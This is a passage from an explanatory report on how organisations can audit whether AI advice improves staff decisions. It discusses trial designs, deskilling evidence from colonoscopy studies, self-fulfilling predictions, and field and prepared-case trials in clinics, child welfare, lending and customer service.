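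The Dane County researchers tested whether the score on one case affected decisions on later ones, and found no significant evidence that it did. Raji and Liu explain why the test could miss such an effect. It reshuffles the order in which the score appears but keeps the share of cases with a score the same, so a judge who responds to that share would behave the same way under every reshuffling.

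Wang and Baiocchi calculate how large the resulting error could be. Suppose that constant use of a tool that is right 80% of the time makes officers 20 points more likely to agree with it, whether it is right or wrong. In a long trial that shows the advice on half of cases, officers would become only 10 points more likely to agree. The trial would then understate the improvement in accuracy by 6 points, because agreeing more often with a tool that is usually right raises accuracy overall, even if officers also follow more of its mistakes. If officers instead tire of the tool's mistakes and follow it less, the trial would overstate the benefit.

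### A trial that can separate the effects

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design. It randomises staff instead of cases, and assigns each person to one of four schedules:

- always have the advice;
- never have it;
- start without it and gain it at a randomly assigned date;
- start with it and lose it at a randomly assigned date.

In any month, the auditor can measure the immediate effect of the advice by comparing people who have just gained it with people who have not yet had it. The auditor can also measure the skilling effect by comparing people who have just lost the advice with people who have never had it. An ordinary stepped wedge can't measure skilling because everyone gains the tool and nobody loses it.

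The design needs many staff. A 12-month trial with monthly changes has 24 schedules, so the Zhejiang lender's 24 officers would allow only one per schedule, far too few for a useful estimate. Changing access quarterly cuts the schedules to eight, which still leaves only three officers on each. People who have switched also stop contributing to later estimates of the global effect, so those estimates become less precise as the trial goes on.

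Wang and Baiocchi simulated the trade-off between this lost precision and the error from randomising cases. When repeated use made people 20 points more likely to agree with the tool, the double wedge gave the more accurate estimate of the global effect once the trial had about 175 decision-makers. When the increase was 5 points, the trial needed about 3,700. A smaller organisation would do better to assign each person to get the advice either always or never. This still measures the global effect, which matters most in deciding whether to keep the tool, but doesn't separate it into its parts.

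Both designs assume that colleagues don't influence one another. If officers discuss the tool over lunch, the lender may have to randomise whole branches.

Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice published between January 2023 and June 2026, and found that only 51 took explicit steps to measure how its effect changed with repeated use. The median trial asked each participant for 28 decisions, which many professionals would make in a few days. The count of 51 is approximate, because an AI research tool selected the studies and first classified them, and a single human reviewer then corrected it on this question 36 times. Even so, the published evidence is clearly much stronger on how people respond to a new tool than on how they respond to a familiar one.

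### Do people lose skill?

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspected adenomas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced the software in late 2021, it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

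In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate in the 648 examinations done without AI was 22.4%, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate in the 734 examinations done with AI was 25.3%.

This is the same pattern as in the lender example. An auditor comparing days with and without AI would report a gain of 2.9 points, but the doctors' adenoma detection rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than it had been before AI was introduced. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same effect may have inflated the average gain of 8.1 points in earlier randomised trials. If doctors in those trials had become worse at working without AI, part of the gain came from a weaker comparison group.

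The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because it compared different patients in different months. On January 1, 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and for more than a third of the patients examined without AI, the researchers did not know why the doctor had ordered the examination. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the groups may have differed in other ways. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their early results had been unusually good by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025),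 Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Other evidence is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial has since produced contrary evidence. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

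| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first and last phases. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors still includes a fall of about five points, close to the fall in Poland. Every doctor also went through the phases in the same order, and there was no group that never had AI, so ordinary learning over the months could have hidden a loss of skill.

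Pedersen and colleagues propose that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish doctors may have been less attentive without AI only while they expected to have it again, and recovered once it was gone. If so, withdrawing a tool does less lasting damage than the Polish result suggests. But the problem would remain in a case-by-case holdout, where staff also move back and forth between cases with and without advice. Even a temporary loss of attention in the cases without advice would make the tool look better than it is.

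### How a tool spoils the data used to check it

Using a tool also changes the records an organisation would normally use to check the tool's accuracy. Suppose a hospital tool flags 100 patients as likely to develop a serious infection, and 40 of them would develop one without treatment. Staff treat the patients early and prevent 30 of the infections. The records then show that only ten of the 100 flagged patients fell ill, so the tool seems to have been wrong about the other 90. Thirty of those predictions were self-defeating, because staff acted on them and prevented the infections.

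A lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If the tool rates restaurants as risky, officers may refuse all but the strongest ones. The restaurants that get loans will mostly repay, and a new model trained on those loans may rate restaurants as safe. This is a form of the selective labels problem, and the tool makes it worse by influencing which applicants officers refuse.

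Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that wants to reduce unnecessary radiotherapy for patients near the end of life. The hospital builds a model to predict who will survive six months, and gives radiotherapy only to patients with a good prognosis. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

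An example with invented numbers shows why the hospital might not notice the harm. Suppose it has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When it gave all of them radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survived six months. Under the policy, the second group gets no radiotherapy and only 20 of them survive. Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. Its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen survivor a better prognosis than a randomly chosen non-survivor (counting ties as half), rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

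Whether a rise in AUC is good or bad depends on what the hospital did before and whom it treats now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work this out for a simple case, in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, the model divides patients into two groups, and the mix of patients stays the same:

| Whom the hospital treats now | Whom it treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
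| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The top row describes a typical warning system. If treatment works, high-risk patients become more like everyone else, and AUC falls. A manager who retires the tool because its accuracy has dropped could be ending a policy that saves lives. The bottom row describes the radiotherapy example. Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, so an auditor can't read the answer directly from the table. But the table does show that accuracy after launch is an unreliable measure of benefit.

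Van Amsterdam and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among patients it gives a 20% risk, about 20% have the predicted outcome. In their setting, if a model is perfectly calibrated both before launch and after staff begin acting on its predictions, the staff's actions have not changed the patients' risk, so the model has been useless for decisions. Many organisations would take this stable calibration as a sign that the tool was working well.

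Comparing advised with unadvised decisions avoids these problems, but it still requires an unadvised group that the tool has not affected.

### Holding cases out to retrain the tool

Organisations also retrain their tools as populations and practices change, and the same distortions can make a retrained tool dangerous. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a serious complication of pregnancy. Doctors prescribe aspirin to women with high scores, which prevents some cases. A new model trained on these women's records would give similar women lower scores, because fewer of the treated women developed pre-eclampsia than the old score predicted. Doctors might then not prescribe the aspirin that had protected the earlier patients.

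Training only on women who had a score but were not given aspirin would not solve this, because their scores were part of the reason doctors left them untreated. Statisticians could try to correct for the treatment, but they would need to know how much the score influenced each doctor's decision. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore propose withholding the score from a random group shortly before each update and training the new model on that group.

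A larger holdout produces a better model but leaves more people without a score. Let *N* be the total number of people, *n* the number in the holdout, *k*₁ the average cost per person without a score, and *k*₂(*n*) the average cost per person with a score trained on *n* people. The total cost is:

total cost = *k*₁ × *n* + *k*₂(*n*) × (*N* − *n*)

The holdout has reached its best size when adding one more person would cost that person as much as it would save everyone else through a better score. Suppose the cost with a score is *c* + *a*/*n*, where *c* is the cost with a perfect model and *a*/*n* is the extra cost from having limited data. The best size is then:

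*n* = √(*aN* / (*k*₁ − *c*))

The holdout therefore grows with the square root of the population. A health service with four times as many patients needs a holdout only twice as large, so a smaller share of its patients go without a score.

For a population with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new model every five years, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated a best holdout size of about 10,300 women out of 400,000. A second method gave about 13,300, but the expected number of pre-eclampsia cases differed by only eight, so the exact size matters little near the best size. They advise choosing a holdout that is slightly too large, because outcomes can worsen much faster when it is too small than when it is too large. Their estimates use simulated data to predict how quickly the model would improve, and a health service would need to repeat the calculation with its own records.

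The ethical objections to withholding advice apply here too. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues answer that a holdout harms only the small group who go without a good score, whereas an outdated or badly retrained model harms everyone who relies on it. That argument fails if harming even one person by withholding a score would be unacceptable. It is also weak if risks have not changed, since the old model would still be accurate.

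One holdout can be used for both retraining and auditing, but the two may require different sizes. About 10,000 women might be enough to retrain the pre-eclampsia score, while the lender needed 22,000 unadvised applications to detect a gain of 1.2 points with a 10% holdout. Officers also still refuse some applicants in the lender's holdout, so training on the loans made there removes the tool's influence on who is refused, but not the effect of the officers' own judgment.

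The method also assumes that staff treat people in the holdout as they would if the score did not exist. The assumption fails if doctors have become less attentive when working without AI, or have learned to guess the score. Where this is a concern, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning some staff only to holdout cases.

Each update also changes the tool that staff have learned to use. Wang and Baiocchi define their four effects on the assumption that the tool stays the same throughout a trial, but large language models often change, and their answers also depend on what each user has asked before. An auditor should record which version of the tool produced each recommendation and not assume that habits formed with one version will suit the next.

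## What trials in working organisations have found

Few trials of AI advice have been run with staff doing their ordinary work. Of the 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 206 took place in a laboratory or used written cases, and 68 took place in the field. Some field trials also make comparisons that don't show whether people decide better with AI advice than without it. The car-lending experiment in *Rise of the Machines* compared an algorithm with human underwriters. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study at a European savings bank, compared investment advice from an AI alone with advice that people and the AI produced together.

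Four other trials come closer. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool in Kenya that checks clinicians' work during a visit. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a risk score in Colorado for the social workers who decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested the effect of giving some business lenders more freedom to adjust an AI's recommendations. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant for customer service agents at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company.

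| Trial | What the researchers randomised | Main outcomes | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agweyu and colleagues | 103 clinicians, who saw 9,691 patients | Treatment failure within 14 days | No significant difference |
| Grimon and Mills | Households, with 4,681 children | Hospital visits linked to maltreatment | Slightly less harm with the score |
| Costello and colleagues | 428 lenders | Customers' later payments and credit scores | Better with more freedom to adjust |
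| Ni and colleagues | Customer service agents | Speed, customer ratings, repeat contacts | Faster, better rated, no fewer repeat contacts |

### Better-rated care without a clear benefit to patients

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, leaves every decision to the clinician and runs in the background while they fill in the patient's record. Each time the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews the notes so far. The clinician then sees a green tick if the model finds no problem, a yellow bell that they may open, or a red pop-up that they must acknowledge before going on.

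Staff at Penda and OpenAI first studied the tool by giving it to about half of Penda's clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares 39,849 visits with and without it. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. But when Penda telephoned the patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

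The randomised trial found the same pattern. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians rated the records of 2,000 visits. When the clinician had the tool, the odds of a more favourable rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 28% to 136%) and 71% higher for the treatment plan (25% to 134%). The main outcome was treatment failure, which covered patients who came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or specialist care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not.

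After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference. The two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics: at one, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician with the tool, and at another only 90 of 675 did, so the raw figures partly reflect differences between clinics. An organisation can reduce this problem by randomising staff separately within each site. The trial did not detect a benefit in either the raw or the adjusted figures.

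Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, and they conclude that any benefit is probably modest. That is fair for the average patient, since few treatments fail, but the interval around the estimated effect doesn't rule out a fall of almost half in the number of failures.

Clinicians can make noticeably fewer errors while patients do about as well as before, because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician writes, and some get worse despite good care. If a quarter of treatment failures result from clinicians' errors and the tool prevents 16% of those errors, the failure rate would fall from 2% to 1.92%. A trial would need about 470,000 patients per arm to detect that, even before allowing for similarities among patients who see the same clinician. The ratings are much more sensitive because the panel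 can judge a decision from every visit.

One weakness of the ratings is that the panel judged the written record. Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the notes may have improved more than the care. On measures closer to what clinicians did, Agweyu and colleagues found no detectable difference in correct antibiotic use, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rate visits from the first study. Its ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors, compared with 13% fewer in the physicians' ratings. A language model may give better ratings to notes that another language model has influenced, so an auditor should not use one as the only judge.

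Much of the advice also went unused. The panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that had triggered red alerts and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases. This looks more like under-reliance than automation bias, although clinicians were right to be wary of the 4% of outputs that were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

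GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable, so the trial is out of date as a test of what AI can advise. But a better model would not necessarily have changed the result much, because the panel approved of most of the red-alert advice and the larger shortfall was in what clinicians did with it. How an organisation introduces a tool may matter as much as the model. In the first study, the effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool, whereas the randomised trial added no incentives to use it. An auditor should therefore describe the training and encouragement along with the software, since a trial measures their combined effect.

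Individual successes are hard to weigh against results like these. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer in Nairobi heard a sign of a heart defect in an infant and referred the child to a specialist. She credited AI Consult and said she would have missed the sign on any other day. The trial's outcome measure could easily miss such a benefit, because a child with an undetected heart defect may seem well for 14 days. But the clinician's guess is the only evidence of what would have happened without the tool, and nobody collects similar stories about problems clinicians missed because the tool showed a green tick.

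### Better decisions that did not follow the score

By contrast, the Colorado trial found some evidence of better outcomes, although staff did not appear to follow the advice. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate, and they investigate about 30%. The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that the child will enter foster care within two years. It uses several hundred facts, mostly about the family's past contact with the agency, but not the new allegation.

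The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Households that were reported again stayed in their original arm, advised or unadvised. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, though consulting it was optional.

Grimon and Mills measured harm through hospital records from across the state. These records suit an audit because they avoid most of the selective labels problem. An agency learns much more about the families it investigates than about those it leaves alone, but a hospital records an injured child in either case. They combined six kinds of hospital visit that doctors and researchers associate with maltreatment, including visits for injuries and drug exposure, into one index. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 0.1. Admissions for injury fell by 21%, from about 17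 to 13 per 100 children.

The evidence is promising but fragile. The fall in the index is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046), and the researchers had specified its six components before the trial but not the index itself. All six components fell, but no single fall is significant at the 5% level. A count of the relevant visits fell by 13%, which could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.10).

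For 11% of children in the advised arm, the team tried to see the score but it was temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about as well as children in the unadvised arm, which supports the idea that seeing the score made the difference.

Teams that saw the score investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who stayed in better health. They did not investigate more children with high scores or fewer with low ones, and the total number of investigations did not change. Grimon and Mills argue that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history and left them freer to discuss the new allegation in light of that history. Notes from the meetings support this explanation, as does the finding that the gains were largest in complicated cases.

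A high score alone is also not a good reason to investigate, because it estimates how much danger a child is in, and the team needs to know how much another visit would reduce that danger. The agency had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score during the previous year, and another visit to them might have added little.

An auditor who judged the Colorado tool by how often staff followed it would have found no shift towards its predictions, and might have wrongly concluded that the county was wasting its money. Treating every departure from the tool's score as an error would have been a worse mistake. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone, although that comparison relies on modelling because no arm of the trial left decisions to the algorithm.

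The estimated effect on racial bias is large but rests on very few children. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median risk than other children with similar risk, a gap that largely disappeared when teams had the score. The sample contained only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the score cut several gaps in harm between groups of children by 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the paper reported that the reductions were highly significant when tested together, but that result came from a software error. Few organisations will have enough cases to settle such questions in one trial.

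Hospital records also omit neglect and abuse that never lead to a hospital visit, and the distress that an investigation causes a family that has done nothing wrong.

### What staff know that the tool does not

The Colorado teams had information the algorithm lacked because they could read the allegation. The lending trial tested this kind of advantage more directly. Suppliers often let business customers pay weeks after delivery, which makes the suppliers lenders. Credit2B, a US company, sells them a credit score for each customer and a recommended limit on what the customer may owe. In late 2018, Costello and colleagues worked with the company to give a random half of its lenders a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit. The lenders' instructions were to use it to reflect their expertise and private information.

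Both groups had the AI's advice, so the trial measured the effect of making overrides easier. An organisation still has to decide whether to do this after it has shown that its tool is useful. Many of these lenders needed Credit2B's report to get a loan approved internally, and some needed a manager's consent to depart from its recommendation. The slider changed the figure in the report itself.

After the slider appeared, the gap between what lenders lent and what the model recommended grew 18% more in the slider group than in the control group. Total lending did not change detectably. Lenders in the slider group made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and moved money towards customers the model rated riskier. Even so, their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the control group's customers.

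The improvement in credit risk came entirely from private firms without social media accounts. A supplier that deals with such a firm every week may know things about it that are not in any database. For public companies, and for private firms with social media accounts, the slider made no detectable difference. Where several lenders competed for the same customer, the slider group took on more credit risk but also won more sales orders. The sales department might prefer those decisions even though an auditor who judged them by repayment would call them worse. The published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), reports lower credit risk and higher sales orders for the slider group's portfolios as a whole.

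These loans are short, so the trial could measure payment within three months, but that is too little time to see how a portfolio performs in a downturn. Some of the evidence is customers' later credit scores, which are predictions rather than payments. Costello also sat on the advisory board of the company whose product the trial tested.

The result seems to conflict with *Rise of the Machines*, in which human underwriters of car loans did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans and much worse on risky and complex ones. The likely explanation is that the people in the two studies had different information and incentives. A supplier has its own dealings with the customer and loses its own money if the customer fails to pay. The car-loan underwriters did worst relative to the algorithm at thresholds where their interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. Whether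 to encourage overrides therefore depends less on the difficulty of a case than on whether staff have relevant information that the tool lacks and a reason to use it well.

Encouraging people to question AI advice may in itself improve their decisions. In the field experiment behind *The Power of Disagreement*, prompting loan officers to question the AI's recommendations made their decisions more accurate and fairer, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

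The Colorado score is a form of logistic regression trained on records from 2010 to 2014, and the Credit2B model is a neural network from 2017, so neither resembles a current system. The trials are still good evidence about how people combine advice with their own knowledge, but weaker evidence about how much that knowledge improves decisions today. A modern language model could read the allegation, or a supplier's emails with its customer, which would reduce the advantage staff had in these trials.

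### When an average gain hides a loss

The slider helped with some customers and had no detectable effect with others. The effect of advice can also differ between staff members, as it did in the Alibaba trial. Agents there answer written complaints about orders on Taobao, the company's shopping site. An AI assistant, which the company built on its Qwen language models in 2023, suggests what the customer's problem is and how to solve it. Agents can send the suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

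On average, agents with the assistant worked faster and received higher customer ratings. Ni and colleagues divided agents into fifths by their ratings before the trial and found that weaker agents improved the most. In the top fifth, access to the assistant lowered ratings, and more customers came back with the same problem within three days. The comparison was with equally well-rated agents who had no assistant, so top performers' tendency to slip back towards the average does not explain the result.

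One possible reason, based on the chat records, is that the assistant made the first step quicker but disrupted a routine that already worked well. Agents handle several conversations at once. When the best agents used the assistant in one of them, they spent longer away from that conversation and answered more slowly in its later stages. This differs from automation bias, since the suggestions themselves need not have been wrong.

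Suppose the tool raises the share of right decisions by 3 percentage points among the weaker 80% of the invented lender's officers and lowers it by 7 points among the best 20%. The average gain is 1 point if everyone handles the same number of files. But if the lender sends its largest loans to its best officers, the advice could lose it money. The lender would do better to give the tool only to the officers who benefit, or to change how it works for the others.

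An auditor can look for such differences by grouping staff by their performance before the trial, then comparing advised and unadvised staff within each group. The auditor has to choose the groups in advance. If they try age, branch, experience and a dozen other divisions afterwards, some group will probably appear to have suffered by chance alone. Each group also needs enough decisions to give a useful estimate. The small number of Black children in Colorado caused the same problem.

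Other side effects are easier to see, but their causes are less clear. At Penda, clinicians with the tool spent about 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run. Yet the trial detected no change in correct antibiotic use. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have chosen cheaper drugs, but the saving came from an unplanned analysis. In the first Penda study, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians improving their own practice, but the clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid the pop-up. An auditor could tell the two apart by watching consultations, or by checking whether the same clinicians do better when the tool is off.

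### Why speed and output do not answer the question

Most of the best-known workplace evidence on AI concerns productivity. *AI and jobs*, a review of that literature by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports gains of about 15% to 30% in field experiments. More than 70% of the experimental studies reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks. A manager might reasonably expect similar gains from an advisory tool, but even real gains would not show that staff were making good decisions.

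Suppose one of the lender's officers decides 20 applications a day without the tool and gets 70% of them right. With the tool, the officer decides 25 a day and gets 68% right.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Applications decided per day | 20 | 25 |
| Right decisions per day | 14 | 17 |
| Wrong decisions per day | 6 | 8 |
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 applications | 300 | 320 |
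| Working days per 1,000 applications | 50 | 40 |

Output rises by 25%, and the number of right decisions per day also goes up. But the lender receives the same number of applications as before, so for every 1,000 it saves ten days of an officer's time and makes 20 more mistakes. This is worthwhile only if each extra mistake does less harm than losing half a day of an officer's time. That may be true of a misfiled form, but it is unlikely for a wrong loan decision and plainly false for a missed infection.

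Counting output is less misleading in customer service, because an agent who gives a bad answer often hears from the customer again within days. Ni and colleagues cite earlier research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on a technical support desk, where an AI assistant increased the number of problems that agents resolved per hour while customer satisfaction and the share of problems resolved hardly changed. Agents there worked faster at about the same quality, which is a clear benefit. A loan officer's mistakes take much longer to appear, if they appear at all, so a count of the day's decisions doesn't show how many were mistakes.

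Satisfaction ratings are not a reliable measure of decision quality, because customers and patients can judge whether someone was quick and polite but often can't tell whether the decision was right. At Alibaba, customers gave higher ratings to agents who had the assistant, yet they came back with the same problem about as often as before. At Penda, patients were equally satisfied whether or not their clinician had the tool, although the expert panel saw a difference in the records.

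## Tests with prepared cases

In a trial on live decisions, the auditor has to wait for outcomes, and many refused applicants never have an outcome to measure. An auditor can avoid the wait by preparing files whose right answer they already know, or pairs of files that differ in one irrelevant feature. Staff decide these cases as they would real ones. The auditor also controls the advice, showing it on only some files and making it wrong on some of those.

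This control allows the tests to be much smaller than the trial on live applications, which needed 40,000 applications per arm. When the invented lender's tool was wrong, the officers made the right decision on ten of 20 applications without the advice and on four of 20 with it. An auditor needs about 36 decisions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 20%, or more if a few officers make all the decisions.

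Right answers can be hard to find. The lender could reuse closed loans, but it only has outcomes for applicants it approved, so the test would include nobody like the people it refuses. A single default also doesn't prove that a loan was a bad decision. The auditor can instead write files in which the answer follows from the facts, such as a file whose accounts contradict the tax return, or ask a panel of experts to agree on an answer, though that answer depends on the quality of their judgement. Right answers are easier to find in hospitals, where a biopsy can often establish what a scan showed.

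### What known-answer experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. To compare tasks scored in different ways, the paper used Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results.

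| People with AI, compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. On average, people did better with the advice than without it, but people with advice did worse than either people alone or the tool alone, whichever was better. An organisation that has to keep a person in charge should care most about the first result. The second matters to one that could hand the decision to the tool or stop using it.

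Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the advice. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

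The experiments predate current models, and their results varied so widely that the average is a poor forecast for any one organisation. The benchmark in the second comparison is also slightly too high, because picking the better of two measured scores after the fact tends to favour a score that was high by luck. If the pattern still holds, though, better models should make the case in the last row of the table more common, where the advice helps staff but they still do worse than the advice alone.

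Later work, most of it medical, is consistent with that. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarises the randomised evidence on language models. In one experiment with written cases, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own. A later trial, in which information arrived in stages, found a modest improvement. Benefits may also depend on who receives the advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists.

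Merging separate human and AI answers by a rule has given a more hopeful result. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than either kind alone, because people and models made different mistakes. But nobody had to read the AI's answer and decide whether to believe it, which is the step where advice most often goes wrong.

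In two experiments with business professionals, the effect of AI depended on the choice of task. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants with access to it worked faster and produced better answers. The researchers designed another task, a business problem, to mislead the model. Its spreadsheet pointed to a wrong answer, which the interview notes corrected. About 84% of consultants without AI solved the problem, compared with 60% to 70% of those with AI. An auditor could therefore get almost any result by choosing the cases, and should draw them at random from the organisation's real workload, or at least match its proportions of easy and hard cases.

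In 2025 Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders reported in *Harvard Business Review* on more than 300 managers and executives who forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues, others consulted ChatGPT, and all could revise their forecasts. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts were worse than those of the discussion group. This is useful evidence that a chatbot can make people overconfident, but weaker evidence about accuracy, because every forecast concerned the same share. If its price had risen sharply, the more optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate. The experiment also compared ChatGPT only with discussion among colleagues, so it can't show whether ChatGPT was worse than no advice.

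### Planting wrong advice

The consultants worked on a case that the AI happened to get wrong. An auditor can also insert errors deliberately, at a known rate, and count how often staff catch them.

Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan with prepared cases in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o if they wished. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians, and the rest had recommendations without errors.

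Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

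The averages also understate the effect because they include three cases on which the second group received sound advice. If that group matched the first group's 90.5% accuracy on those cases, it must have been right on only about 62% of the cases with planted errors to average 76.1% over all six, a gap of about 29 points.

Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

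### Separating useful reliance from automation bias

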